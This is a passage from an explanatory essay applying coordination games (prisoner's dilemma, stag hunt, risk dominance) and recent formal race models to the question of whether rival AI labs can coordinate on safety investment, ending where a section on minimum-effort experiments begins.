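# Can rival AI labs coordinate on safety investment? The evidence from coordination games

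## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: the difference and why it matters

Safety investment is the money, compute, staff or time that an AI lab puts into making its systems safe, and it slows the lab down. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable AI systems, and each risks falling behind the others when it tests a model for longer or moves researchers to safety work. A lab may race, developing capabilities as fast as it can, or it may pace itself, developing them only as fast as safety work can keep up. The result of either choice depends on what rival labs do, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations.

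Competition between AI labs is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. It describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents its opponents' view in the same way, with each side better off racing whatever the other does.

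The employees' sentence fits a stag hunt as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a lab loses out by slowing down alone. But in a stag hunt, a lab that expects its rivals to slow down does best by joining them. The two games look alike to a lab that fears being the only careful one, but they call for different remedies.

### Two labs and a payoff matrix

Suppose two equally strong labs, A and B, each choose whether to invest in safety or skimp on it, without knowing what the other will choose. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one skimps, it releases its products sooner and earns 8, while the other earns 2. These payoffs and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and are not estimates for real companies.

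A payoff matrix lists what each player earns from every combination of choices. Here A picks the row and B the column, and A's earnings come first in each cell:

| | B invests | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A skimps** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

So far the labs are only competing for shares of a fixed market, since the payoffs in every cell add up to 10. Each lab does better by skimping on safety, whatever the other does (8 instead of 5 if the other invests, 5 instead of 2 if the other skimps). If both skimp, each gets 5, the same as if both had invested.

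The payoffs change if skimping can cause a catastrophe that ruins both labs and leaves each with 0. The probability is p1 if one lab skimps, p2 if both do, and zero if neither does. A lab that cares about its average result multiplies each payoff by the chance of no catastrophe. A lone skimper then expects 8 × (1 − p1), its rival 2 × (1 − p1), and two skimpers 5 × (1 − p2) each. Two labs that invest still earn 5 each.

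The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the letters game theorists use for these four payoffs by their traditional names. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect alone, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. How the four payoffs rank determines which game the labs are playing.

### When skimping pays whatever the rival does

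Let p1 be 0.1 and p2 be 0.2. The expected payoffs are now:

| | B invests | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 5, 5 | 1.8, 7.2 |
| **A skimps** | 7.2, 1.8 | 4, 4 |

If B invests, A earns 7.2 by skimping and 5 by investing. If B skimps, A earns 4 by skimping and 1.8 by investing. A should therefore skimp either way, and so should B, which faces the same payoffs. They end up with 4 each when they could have had 5 each by investing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, defined by the payoff order T > R > P > S (here, 7.2 > 5 > 4 > 1.8).

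Mutual skimping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. When both labs skimp, a lab that switched to investing would see its payoff drop from 4 to 1.8, whereas when both invest, either could raise its payoff from 5 to 7.2 by skimping.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect every time, and Flood and Dresher saw the game as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever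 the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

### When both outcomes are stable

Raise the danger, so that p1 is 0.4 and p2 is 0.5:

| | B invests | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 5, 5 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| **A skimps** | 4.8, 1.2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B invests, A earns 5 by investing and 4.8 by skimping, because the extra market share no longer makes up for a 40 percent chance of ruin. If B skimps, A still does better by skimping, earning 2.5 rather than 1.2. Leaving aside randomized strategies, the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs invest and another where both skimp. Both labs prefer the first, which makes it the efficient equilibrium.

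A coordination game is one with several equilibria, in which each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A stag hunt is a coordination game in which one equilibrium is better for all and another is safer for each. In the letters above, R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P in between in either order. Some writers call the stag hunt an "assurance game" or "trust game".

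The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes men hunting a deer. Each knows that he must stay at his post, but would run after a hare if one came within reach. Rousseau put no values on the animals. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives a share of the stag a value of 4 and a hare 3, with nothing for a man who waits for the stag alone. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's examples of two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a meadow. Hume added that a thousand people could never manage to drain the meadow. Economists later tested this idea on smaller groups with the minimum-effort game.

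In the two-lab example, the dilemma ends when a lab no longer gains by skimping while its rival stays careful. This happens when 8 × (1 − p1) falls below 5, or when p1 exceeds 0.375. The calculation doesn't include the danger of both labs skimping. A lab could therefore believe that an all-out race would very probably end in disaster and still be tempted to skimp, as long as it thought skimping alone was fairly safe. If p1 were 0.1 and p2 were 0.7, for instance, the labs would be in a game of chicken, in which each wants to skimp while the other stays careful.

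The result also depends heavily on counting ruin as 0, which treats a catastrophe as only the loss of the business. If a lab put ruin at −22, because people die or because its founders care what happens to the world, it would no longer be tempted to skimp when its rival invests once p1 passed 10 percent.

The coordination problem disappears when p1 is 0.7 and p2 is 0.9. If its rival invests, a lab earns 5 by investing and 2.4 by skimping. If its rival skimps, it earns 0.6 by investing and 0.5 by skimping. Investing is best in both cases, so neither lab needs any assurance from the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar range of games in a model of two rival states. How bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system helps determine whether the states face a race, a trust game or what they call "safe harmony". In published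 models of rivalry between labs, the type of game also depends on assumptions about the race.

### How sure a lab has to be

Knowing that the labs are in a stag hunt is not enough to predict which of the two Nash equilibria they will reach. In either one, a lab that changes course alone does worse. The difficulty is strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other players will choose rather than about the payoffs. A and B may each know every payoff in the matrix, and know that the other knows it, and still be unsure what the other will do.

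In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how to choose between equilibria, based on payoff dominance and risk dominance. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one every player prefers, here mutual investment. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is less dangerous to aim for. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, each player in the risk-dominant equilibrium makes the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to make either. If its rival is equally likely to invest or skimp, a lab expects 3.1 from investing (the average of 5 and 1.2) and 3.65 from skimping (the average of 4.8 and 2.5). Mutual skimping is therefore risk-dominant, although both labs prefer mutual investment.

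Harsanyi and Selten's own test gives the same answer. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A lab loses 0.2 by abandoning mutual investment and 1.3 by abandoning mutual skimping. The products are 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) for investment and 1.69 (1.3 × 1.3) for skimping, so mutual skimping is risk-dominant.

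When the criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, though they knew the justification was open to question. The usual argument is that players who could talk would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and since they all know this, they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, objected that this comes close to assuming that groups are rational. They described a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people gain if both accept, but Van Damme and Carlsson thought many would hesitate, even after a chance to talk.

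That bet is worth taking only if the stranger is at least 90 percent likely to accept. Every stag hunt has a threshold of this kind, the critical belief, which is the lowest probability of the other player cooperating at which cooperating is worth the risk. To find it for the labs, let q be the probability that B invests. A then expects

- 5q + 1.2(1 − q) from investing, and
- 4.8q + 2.5(1 − q) from skimping.

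Investing is the better choice for A when 0.2q is greater than 1.3(1 − q), where q is the probability A assigns to B investing. The 0.2 is what A gains by investing when B also invests, and the 1.3 is what A loses by investing when B doesn't. Solving for q gives 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87, so A should invest only if it thinks B is at least 87 percent likely to do the same. Even a lab that put the chance at 80 percent should skimp.

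The threshold moves quickly with the danger:

| p1 | p2 | Lone skimper (T) | Both invest (R) | Both skimp (P) | Lone investor (S) | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is high enough |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Stag hunt | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Stag hunt | 28% |
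| 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Investing always best | None needed |

A stag hunt just past the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma is thus nearly as hard to escape as the dilemma itself, while one far from that boundary, where the danger is high, is fairly easy to escape. Saying only that the labs are in a stag hunt leaves out how far they are from the boundary, which is the number that matters most.

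There is also a theoretical reason to expect coordination to fail near the edge. Earlier work by van Damme and Carlsson showed that, in games with two players and two choices, slight doubt about the payoffs can be enough to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose each lab makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of p1, and p2 is always 0.1 higher. A lab whose estimate is below 0.375 skimps, since that is best whatever its rival does. A lab whose estimate is 0.38 would invest if it were 97 percent sure that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and may well be below 0.375, so the lab can't be that sure and skimps. A lab at 0.39 may face a rival at 0.38, so it skimps too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to 0.5, where a lab needs only even odds that its rival will invest. Similar reasoning starts from estimates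 so high that a lab invests whatever its rival does, and shows that labs invest at estimates down to 0.5. Between 0.375 and 0.5, then, two labs that would both prefer mutual investment skimp because neither can rule out that the other sees less danger.

### What could change the outcome

In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about the rival doesn't help. Even if A were certain that B would invest, A would earn 7.2 by skimping and only 5 by investing. It also doesn't help if both labs sincerely believe that restraint would be better for everyone, since that belief is part of the dilemma. Somebody has to change the payoffs, or the labs need an agreement that a court, regulator or other body can enforce. With the numbers above (p1 at 0.1, p2 at 0.2), skimping earns 2.2 more than investing whatever the rival does, so a penalty above 2.2 on every lab that skimps would make investing the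 best choice in all cases.

The design of the penalty matters, though. Suppose the agreement lapses as soon as both labs break it, so a lab is penalized only if it skimps while its rival invests. A penalty of 2.5 cuts the lone skimper's payoff from 7.2 to 4.7, which is less than the 5 from mutual investment, so a lab no longer gains by skimping on a rival that invests. Two skimpers still get 4 each. This turns the dilemma into a stag hunt with a critical belief of 88 percent, which is progress, but rather fragile, because each lab must be at least that confident that the other will invest.

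In a stag hunt, changing expectations can be enough. Once A has good reason to think that B will invest, A wants to invest too, without any threat of punishment. Inspections, a published policy or a record of past restraint could each supply that reason, as long as the rival believes it. Changing the payoffs also helps, because it lowers how confident a lab must be that its rival will invest. In the 87 percent case, a penalty of 0.5 on every lab that skimps would lower the threshold to 53 percent. Paying 0.5 to a lab that invests alone, as insurance, would lower it to 80 percent.

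None of this makes mutual investment certain. Two labs can both want it, and each know that the other wants it, but still underinvest because neither is sure enough that the other will invest. Economists call this a coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that the term can mean either that the players reach no equilibrium or that they settle on one that is worse for all of them than another. People who worry about a race that no lab wants have the second meaning in mind. Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the laboratory experiments and concluded that such failures are probably the exception. We can't tell from the theory alone how often they happen, because it doesn't specify how players form their expectations.

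Labs also meet more than once, and repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, which gives an average of two and a half rounds. Two players who cooperate until somebody defects, and defect from then on, each earn 2 a round, or 5 in total on average. A player who always defects against such a partner earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4.5. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, because two constant defectors average 2.5 each, while a conditional cooperator who meets one averages only 1.5. In Skyrms's view, repetition replaces the prisoner's dilemma's problem of cooperation with the stag hunt's, without solving it. For AI labs, even this change depends on there being later rounds.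 A catastrophe would end the game, and so might a lead that the other lab could never close.

The analysis so far assumes that both labs see the same danger, but real labs may not. Suppose A accepts the stag hunt numbers, with p1 at 0.4 and p2 at 0.5, while B thinks the risks are 0.1 and 0.2. B therefore thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and skimps on safety whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to skimp too, for an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mixed case, in which one player's preference for defecting regardless is enough to make a willing cooperator defect too. A then joins a race that it believes has a 50 percent chance of ruining both labs.

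## Formal models of competing labs: when restraint can be stable

The payoffs in the two-lab example were chosen to illustrate each type of game. A formal model of the race instead derives the payoffs from assumptions about how speed helps a lab win, how it adds to the danger, and what rivals can see of one another. Several such models appeared in 2025 and 2026, and their results differ on whether competing labs can hold back.

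The approach goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity, and disaster is worth 0 to every team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

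Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance. Every team would be better off if all chose full safety, but each would then gain by lowering its own safety slightly, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

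The danger therefore grows with enmity, with the importance of risk-taking relative to skill (a lower μ) and, in most cases, with the number of teams. It also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the model gives no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public.

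In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued, without a formal model, that companies and governments can change how much labs stand to gain from cooperating. Five factors make cooperation more likely: high trust that others will cooperate, a shared upside if everyone does, low exposure for a lab that cooperates alone, a low advantage for one that exploits it, and a shared downside if nobody cooperates. Trust is the probability q from the two-lab example, and the other four factors concern its payoffs R, S, T and P, in that order.

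### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm picks a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm.

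Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face the same hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives), which may grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Safety advances by itself, so the firms decide only whether to move ahead of it. The model therefore covers pacing but not how much labs spend on safety work.

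Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so both firms profit when both advance. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh then compare two ways of playing. In one, both firms race forever. In the other, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. They measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as under the true hazard. Their first theorem classifies the possibilities by the effective hazard. It considers equilibria in which the firms' strategies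 depend only on their current positions and remain in equilibrium from any starting point.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Both cutoffs are amounts of profit growth. Each firm's profits grow at α − β when both race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so pacing reduces each firm's growth by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that reduction, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms get the outcome they prefer and only people outside the firms have grounds for complaint.

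A firm that slows down alone loses more than it would if both slowed, because its own growth falls by (1 − g)α while its rival's growth continues to reduce its profits. If the rival never slows, racing is therefore the best response until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, the amount a firm gains when its rival slows too. Within that range, the hazard is high enough that both firms do better by slowing together than by racing, but too low to justify slowing alone.

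In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit. For two firms tied on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345.

Now suppose one firm has a small lead of 0.1 units of capability, and the frontier is at the threshold. If the leader races, it earns 0.345 whatever its rival plans to do, because a follower at full speed can't close the gap. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and earns only 0.340 in total. If the rival paces instead, the leader earns about 0.370.

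These incentives are a mild version of a stag hunt's. The leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the rival pacing above roughly 17 percent. In the two-lab example, that threshold could be as high as 87 percent. The threshold is lower here because the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model watches its rival and can speed up again, so it loses only a small lead if its trust is misplaced.

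Restraint also has to start early. When the frontier is well above the threshold, firms that wait for safety to catch up forgo growth for a long time, and the danger continues while they wait because existing systems remain in use. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two firms level with each other wait only when they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold, a distance they cover in 0.12 units of time when both race. When they are farther above the threshold, both do better by continuing to race.

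Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. But faster safety progress doesn't guarantee it. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, AI companies have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only when it is deployed.

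If both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race, its rival finds out after L units of time and races in response. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps until disaster strikes because both now advance at full speed. A longer lag makes this lead more valuable. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium sustains joint pacing at any lag. At intermediate risk, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing holds only for lags up to a critical length. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because even an undetected race is too dangerous to be worth starting. But with any lag above zero, joint racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how high the hazard.

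With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the formula gives a critical lag of about 0.61 units of time. The head start then raises the cheating lab's profits 36 percent above those of a level race. At a hazard of 0.6, close to the lower cutoff, the critical lag shrinks to 0.09. These units are not calibrated to months or years, but the pattern resembles that of the two-lab example, where restraint was most fragile near the edge of the stag-hunt range.

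If the lag never ends, so that each firm fixes its speed permanently without ever seeing its rival's, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. At the constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that races against a pacer earns 0.417, two pacers earn 0.40 each, two racers earn 0.345 each, and a firm that paces against a racer earns 0.256. The same hazard and profits produced a stag hunt when the firms could respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator from METR, an organization that tests AI models.

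Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only give them a reason to cut corners. Firms that can change their safety level at any moment can also use that information to detect cheating.

### A race for a commercial prize

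*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a much bleaker answer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. A lab that chooses a lower share reaches the end of the period later, which gives safety researchers time to learn how to make later, stronger models less dangerous.

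In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps a stake in the industry, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that stake. The first lab to arrive doesn't always win the prize, but a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must cut the hazard before a lab will accept it. An industry that sets one research share for every lab would require a cut of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. With three labs, each accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. A lab that slows down alone gets a third of the safety it would get if all three slowed down, but bears the full loss from its own delay, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. It also improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing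 lab therefore refuses any delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month, 33 times the industry's figure.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
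| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose it. The first row is therefore an input, and the model's contribution is the comparison with the other rows. That comparison changes with the inputs. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If racing carries less than about a 12 percent chance, the labs would not put half their computing power into research, however strong the contest.

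One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs to the same cut. The other two labs still account for most of the hazard and still compete with each other.

Nor would a voluntary agreement hold. Gan's payoff formula shows how strong the temptation is. Measured in multiples of a lab's stake, and with the other two labs always making the same choice as each other, the expected payoffs are roughly:

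| | The others keep the common rule | The others race |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab keeps the common rule** | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| **The lab races** | 2.24 | 0.48 |

Each lab would be more than three times better off if all kept the rule than if all raced, but each does better by racing no matter what the others do, so this is a clear prisoner's dilemma. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which leaves every lab free to choose its speed.

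Gan attributes most of the racing to the prize, though the share depends on the order of the calculation. If the prize no longer goes to faster labs, the labs cut research to 0.33 percent and the risk drops to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to account for all the hazard it creates, removing the prize then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The prize and the hazard that labs ignore multiply each other's effects, and neither alone would make labs race at anything like 50 percent.

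In Gan's model, labs offset part of the benefit of added safety spending by speeding up their capability research. When every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs put 75 percent into capability research instead of 50, and the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. A more radical remedy, immediate publication of all capability findings, works better in the model. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

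### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race because each lab accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The reduction in hazard that a lab requires to accept a month's delay rises from 5 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed and less to safety.

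Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier found the reverse in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, more powerful technologies have a better chance of winning a prize.

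Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium in Polborn's game, because a developer that stays careful when everyone else has dropped all restrictions lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Sometimes there are also equilibria in which all developers show the same restraint. In an example where a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, a sole developer would take no risk. Two developers take some risk even in the safest equilibrium, and the amount depends on how much being slightly more reckless improves the chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 6.7 percent if a developer that is 10 percent more reckless than its rival wins 57 percent of the time, and 42 percent if it wins 95 percent of the time.

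With five developers, the two figures fall to 4.5 and 32 percent. In a larger field, a developer that is slightly more reckless is less likely to beat everyone else, but, as Polborn notes, its own loss from causing a catastrophe is just as great no matter how many others die.

The effect of group size therefore depends on how much each lab adds to the total danger. Gan's standard case holds the industry's hazard constant as labs join, so each lab's share shrinks. When Gan gives each lab a fixed hazard, labs may do less research in a larger field, but total risk still rises as the field grows from one to five labs in every calibrated case. Polborn's result also applies only to the safest equilibrium and does not show whether a large group would reach it.

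### The best case for a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, gives the clearest statement of the dilemma, though it is about countries, with the United States and China in mind. In its model, two countries each choose between keeping a baseline pace and accelerating while neglecting risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and at equal speeds each has an even chance. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents catastrophe or conflict.

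Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increase is worth (0.5 − x) times the difference between the payoffs for finishing first and second. If that value exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is a coordination game.

Suppose x is 0.25 and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so that accelerating gains 2. The countries are in a dilemma if the shared cost c is 1.5 and in a stag hunt if it is 3. The critical belief in such a stag hunt is the gain divided by the shared cost, here 2/3, so a country should hold back if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will. Even odds are enough only if the shared cost is at least twice the gain.

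Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with a probability p in each round that it does not. When p is close to 1, the returns from each round before AGI matter most, and the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the baseline if mutual restraint gives them higher returns per round than mutual acceleration. As p falls, the final prize matters more relative to those returns. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when the countries believe AGI is near, which is also when restraint matters most.

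The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may be the strongest reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will hold labs back. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms in the model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. An executive could therefore sincerely warn of disaster, lobby for regulation and build as fast as possible without contradiction. Tan's *The Suicide Region* makes a similar argument about the United States and China. Ruin that would strike both countries alike counts equally against racing and holding back, so it doesn't affect either country's choice.

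The risk of ruin cancels out of a lab's decision completely only if ruin is equally likely whether or not that lab races. In RAND's model, this holds for a country whose rival has already accelerated, because both countries will suffer c whatever it does. But if the rival has held back, a country that accelerates brings the whole of c on itself. The argument from shared ruin therefore explains very well why labs already in a race stay in it, but much less well why a lab would be the first to break a truce.

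Even in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may gain. In Gan's standard case, by contrast, a slight slowdown by one lab leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

### Assumptions that decide the type of game

However large a shared loss would be, it restrains a lab only to the extent that the lab's own choice changes the chance of that loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm. A firm that slows down while an equally capable rival races doesn't move the frontier or reduce the danger, which is why racing can be stable even when both firms would prefer a slower pace. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share to the total danger, so a lab that slows down always reduces it, but a lab that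 races among careful rivals also adds only its own share. Which model is more accurate depends on the technical question of whether the worst accident would come from the most capable system or could come from any lab's system.

The incentive to race depends on how much better winning is than losing. Polborn shows that if a small advantage is decisive enough, complete recklessness becomes the only equilibrium, however little the developers care about winning. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the prize is so lopsided, since the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. In the RAND example, halving the value of coming first from 8 to 4 halves the gain from accelerating. With a shared cost of 1.5, this changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt with a critical belief of 67 percent. People who disagree about whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma may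 therefore be disagreeing about how long a lead in AI lasts.

Gan's conclusions differ so much from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because the models make different assumptions about observability. In Gan's model, labs commit to one research share for the whole takeoff period, so a lab that breaks the common rule keeps its head start to the end. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to a rival immediately or after a lag. Gan accepts that labs might behave differently if they could respond to one another. Real companies change course within months, which counts against treating their choices as fixed, but they can see only part of what their rivals are doing.

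Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Gan likewise leaves out all losses beyond the labs' own stakes. If executives also weighed the harm to everyone else, as in the two-lab example, racing would be the only stable outcome at fewer levels of risk. But their rivals would have to do the same. In Polborn's model, whether a given level of restraint can last depends only on the developer that values winning most, however much the others care about the harm.

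## Group size: the minimum-effort experiments

Polborn's model left open whether a large group of developers would reach its safest equilibrium. Economists have studied that kind of question in the laboratory with the minimum-effort game, which extends the stag hunt to larger groups and several levels of effort. Each player receives a payoff based on the lowest effort in the group, minus the cost of their own effort. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares the game to a faculty meeting that can't start until the last professor arrives. All the professors want to start on time, but nobody wants to wait, so each tries to arrive just when the last of the others does.

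### The 1990 experiment

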